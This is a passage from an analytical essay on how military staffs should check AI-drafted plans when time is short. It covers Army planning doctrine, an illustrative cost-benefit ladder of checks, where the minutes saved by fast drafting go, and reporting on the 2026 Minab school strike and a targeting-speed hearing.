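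A Navy training manual from 1991 contains a default for hurried crews too. It warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe may be faulty, and recommends getting as many friendly aircraft as possible to look at a contact that doesn't respond. If there is no time, the crew must assume the contact is hostile. This default reflects a judgment, made in advance, about which error is worse. It will suit a ship under attack much better than one near a civilian air route.

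Heavy reliance on a machine can be right when good evidence supports it. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) describes how Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The launch leaves little time to think, but the stronger reason to rely on the computer is that it does this job better than the pilot. Launches are also similar enough to test repeatedly, while river crossings under fire vary too much for that.

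### Doctrine for hurried planning

Army doctrine already covers planning in a hurry, with methods that predate language models. Under Field Manual 5-0, a commander who is short of time can limit the number of options or direct the staff to develop only one. By a familiar rule of thumb, a headquarters uses one-third of the available time and leaves the rest to the units below it. For changes during an operation, the Army has a separate rapid process, in which the staff looks for a timely solution, rather than the best one, within the commander's existing intent.

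When time is short, staffs consider fewer options largely because each takes so long to write. A model can write three as quickly as one, but the staff still needs time to read each of them, so a single well-checked option may be better than three that nobody has read. The one-third rule is at least as important as before. If the boats leave in six hours, the brigade staff gets two under the rule, and the battalions get the other four to find guides, load ammunition and rehearse. If the staff spends five hours on its review, the battalions have only one hour to prepare.

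CSET warns that organisations may over-rely on these tools because they seem easy to use, especially in extreme situations when people accept more risk. It recommends preparing forces to change the software's settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. In practice, the brigade could use a quiet week, when officers have time to argue about the choices, to decide which checks it will drop first, which it will never drop, and which drill it will use if the tool fails.

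### A ladder of checks

When time is short, the staff should start with the check that gains the most per minute. Suppose 15 of every 100 options are unsound. Six depend on an outdated position for the enemy's reserve, four have march times that are too short, and five fail only once the enemy responds. Catching an unsound option saves 4 points. The figures below are invented and leave out wrongly rejected options.

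| Check | Time | Unsound options caught per 100 | Gain per option | Gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the latest report on the reserve | 2 minutes | 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Measure the march again | 5 minutes | 4 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Wargame the option | 60 minutes | 3 | 0.12 | 0.002 |

If each minute of delay loses 0.01 points, the staff should make the first two checks and skip the wargame, which would gain 0.12 points but lose 0.60 by taking an hour. The wargame is worth playing if there is no penalty for that delay. A staff with a good log of past failures could replace the numbers in this table with its own.

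On that basis, a brigade might plan its checks as follows. The checks on each row include those on the rows above.

| Time | What the staff checks |
|---|---|
| Two minutes | Whether the task is one the tool has approval for; whether the newest direct report still supports the fact on which the plan most depends; when the commander can still call it off |
| Twenty minutes | March times against a separate map; each specialist's part of the plan; a short list of necessary judgments, written before reading; the enemy's most damaging response |
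| Two hours | The full review sequence; a short wargame; repairs, and a second look at whatever the repairs changed; the fallback |

Nobody can review a whole plan in two minutes, so the staff mainly checks whether the tool's past record still applies. Suppose 95% of the tool's resupply plans for surveyed roads have been sound. If tonight's road has been surveyed and the bridge report is only an hour old, the staff can rely on that record. If floods have hit the road since the survey, the staff can infer very little from the record, and a rehearsed drill is probably safer. Under fire, the drill may also be dangerous, so the staff has to compare its risk with the plan's instead of rejecting the plan automatically.

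With twenty minutes available, the number of people matters as much as the time. Four specialists reading separate parts of the plan simultaneously use 80 minutes of staff effort but delay the brigade by only twenty. They still need a few minutes together at the end to look for conflicts between the parts. One officer should also ask what could be done in stages. To limit the loss if the plan is bad, the brigade might send the infantry over immediately and hold the tanks until scouts have confirmed that the bridge is standing.

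When officers have only two hours, improving their own fallback plan can be worth more than checking the machine's option. The careful check on the 60% option was worth only 0.06 points. If the officers could use the same time to make their own plan worth 0.1 points more, they should do that instead. They would also have a better plan to use if the network went down.

Researchers haven't tested this ladder. A brigade could try it in an exercise by planting known flaws in old plans, giving similar teams two, twenty or 120 minutes, and counting the flaws each team finds and the sound plans it rejects. The counts would provide measured values for s and f, which may be much worse at two minutes than officers expect.

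### Where the saved minutes go

Fast drafting can give people more time to think, as vendors and commanders often say, but a headquarters could also use the time to act sooner, produce more plans or manage with fewer people. Suppose a staff used to spend 50 minutes writing a plan and 10 checking it. A tool that drafts in one minute leaves 59 minutes for checking. If the commander instead asks for six plans an hour, the staff can check each one for only nine minutes, one less than before, and six times as many plans go out.

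Direct measurements of what staffs do with the time AI saves are hard to find. CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, a commentary by academics, quotes the head of US Central Command as saying that AI tools can turn work that took hours or days into seconds. It also reports, second-hand, that an Army corps used AI to cut an intelligence-processing team from 2,000 people to 20. A headquarters that makes such cuts may have far fewer people left to notice an error. Neither statement gives the time spent on checks before or after AI was introduced.

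A staff can measure whether it uses the time saved for checking by recording when each draft arrived, when somebody began to check it and when the commander approved it. If drafting time falls by three hours and checking time stays at ten minutes, the staff has used none of the saved time for extra checking. That may still be the right choice, because the battalions may have needed those three hours more than the staff did. Further checking is worthwhile only while the benefit of each extra minute outweighs the harm from the delay.

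### The targeting-speed hearing

At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They argued that people have less time to intervene as AI takes a larger part in identifying and recommending targets. This testimony is only indirect evidence about how planners behave, because a headquarters may approve many similar targeting decisions a day, while a staff usually adopts far fewer courses of action, each with many more parts.

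Much of the public argument concerns the American strike of 28 February 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 168 children, according to Iranian state media. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that some Democrats in Congress asked whether AI was partly at fault. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that humans make the decisions.

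Published accounts differ on what caused the Minab school strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed human analysts for missing changes in satellite images. In that account, the site would have been on a target list prepared long in advance, and people would have reviewed it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* relays a Bloomberg report on an unpublished Pentagon investigation. Officials familiar with the investigation described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. The article adds that the available reporting doesn't establish that AI independently decided on the attack. It is therefore unclear how much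 AI or haste contributed.

The accounts do agree that the targeting records were out of date. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. If so, a reviewer who checked the target against that database would have found nothing wrong, however long the check took. The brigade at the bridge should therefore use its two-minute check on the enemy's reserve to ask a scout who can see the camp, rather than consult the database that the planning tool has already read.
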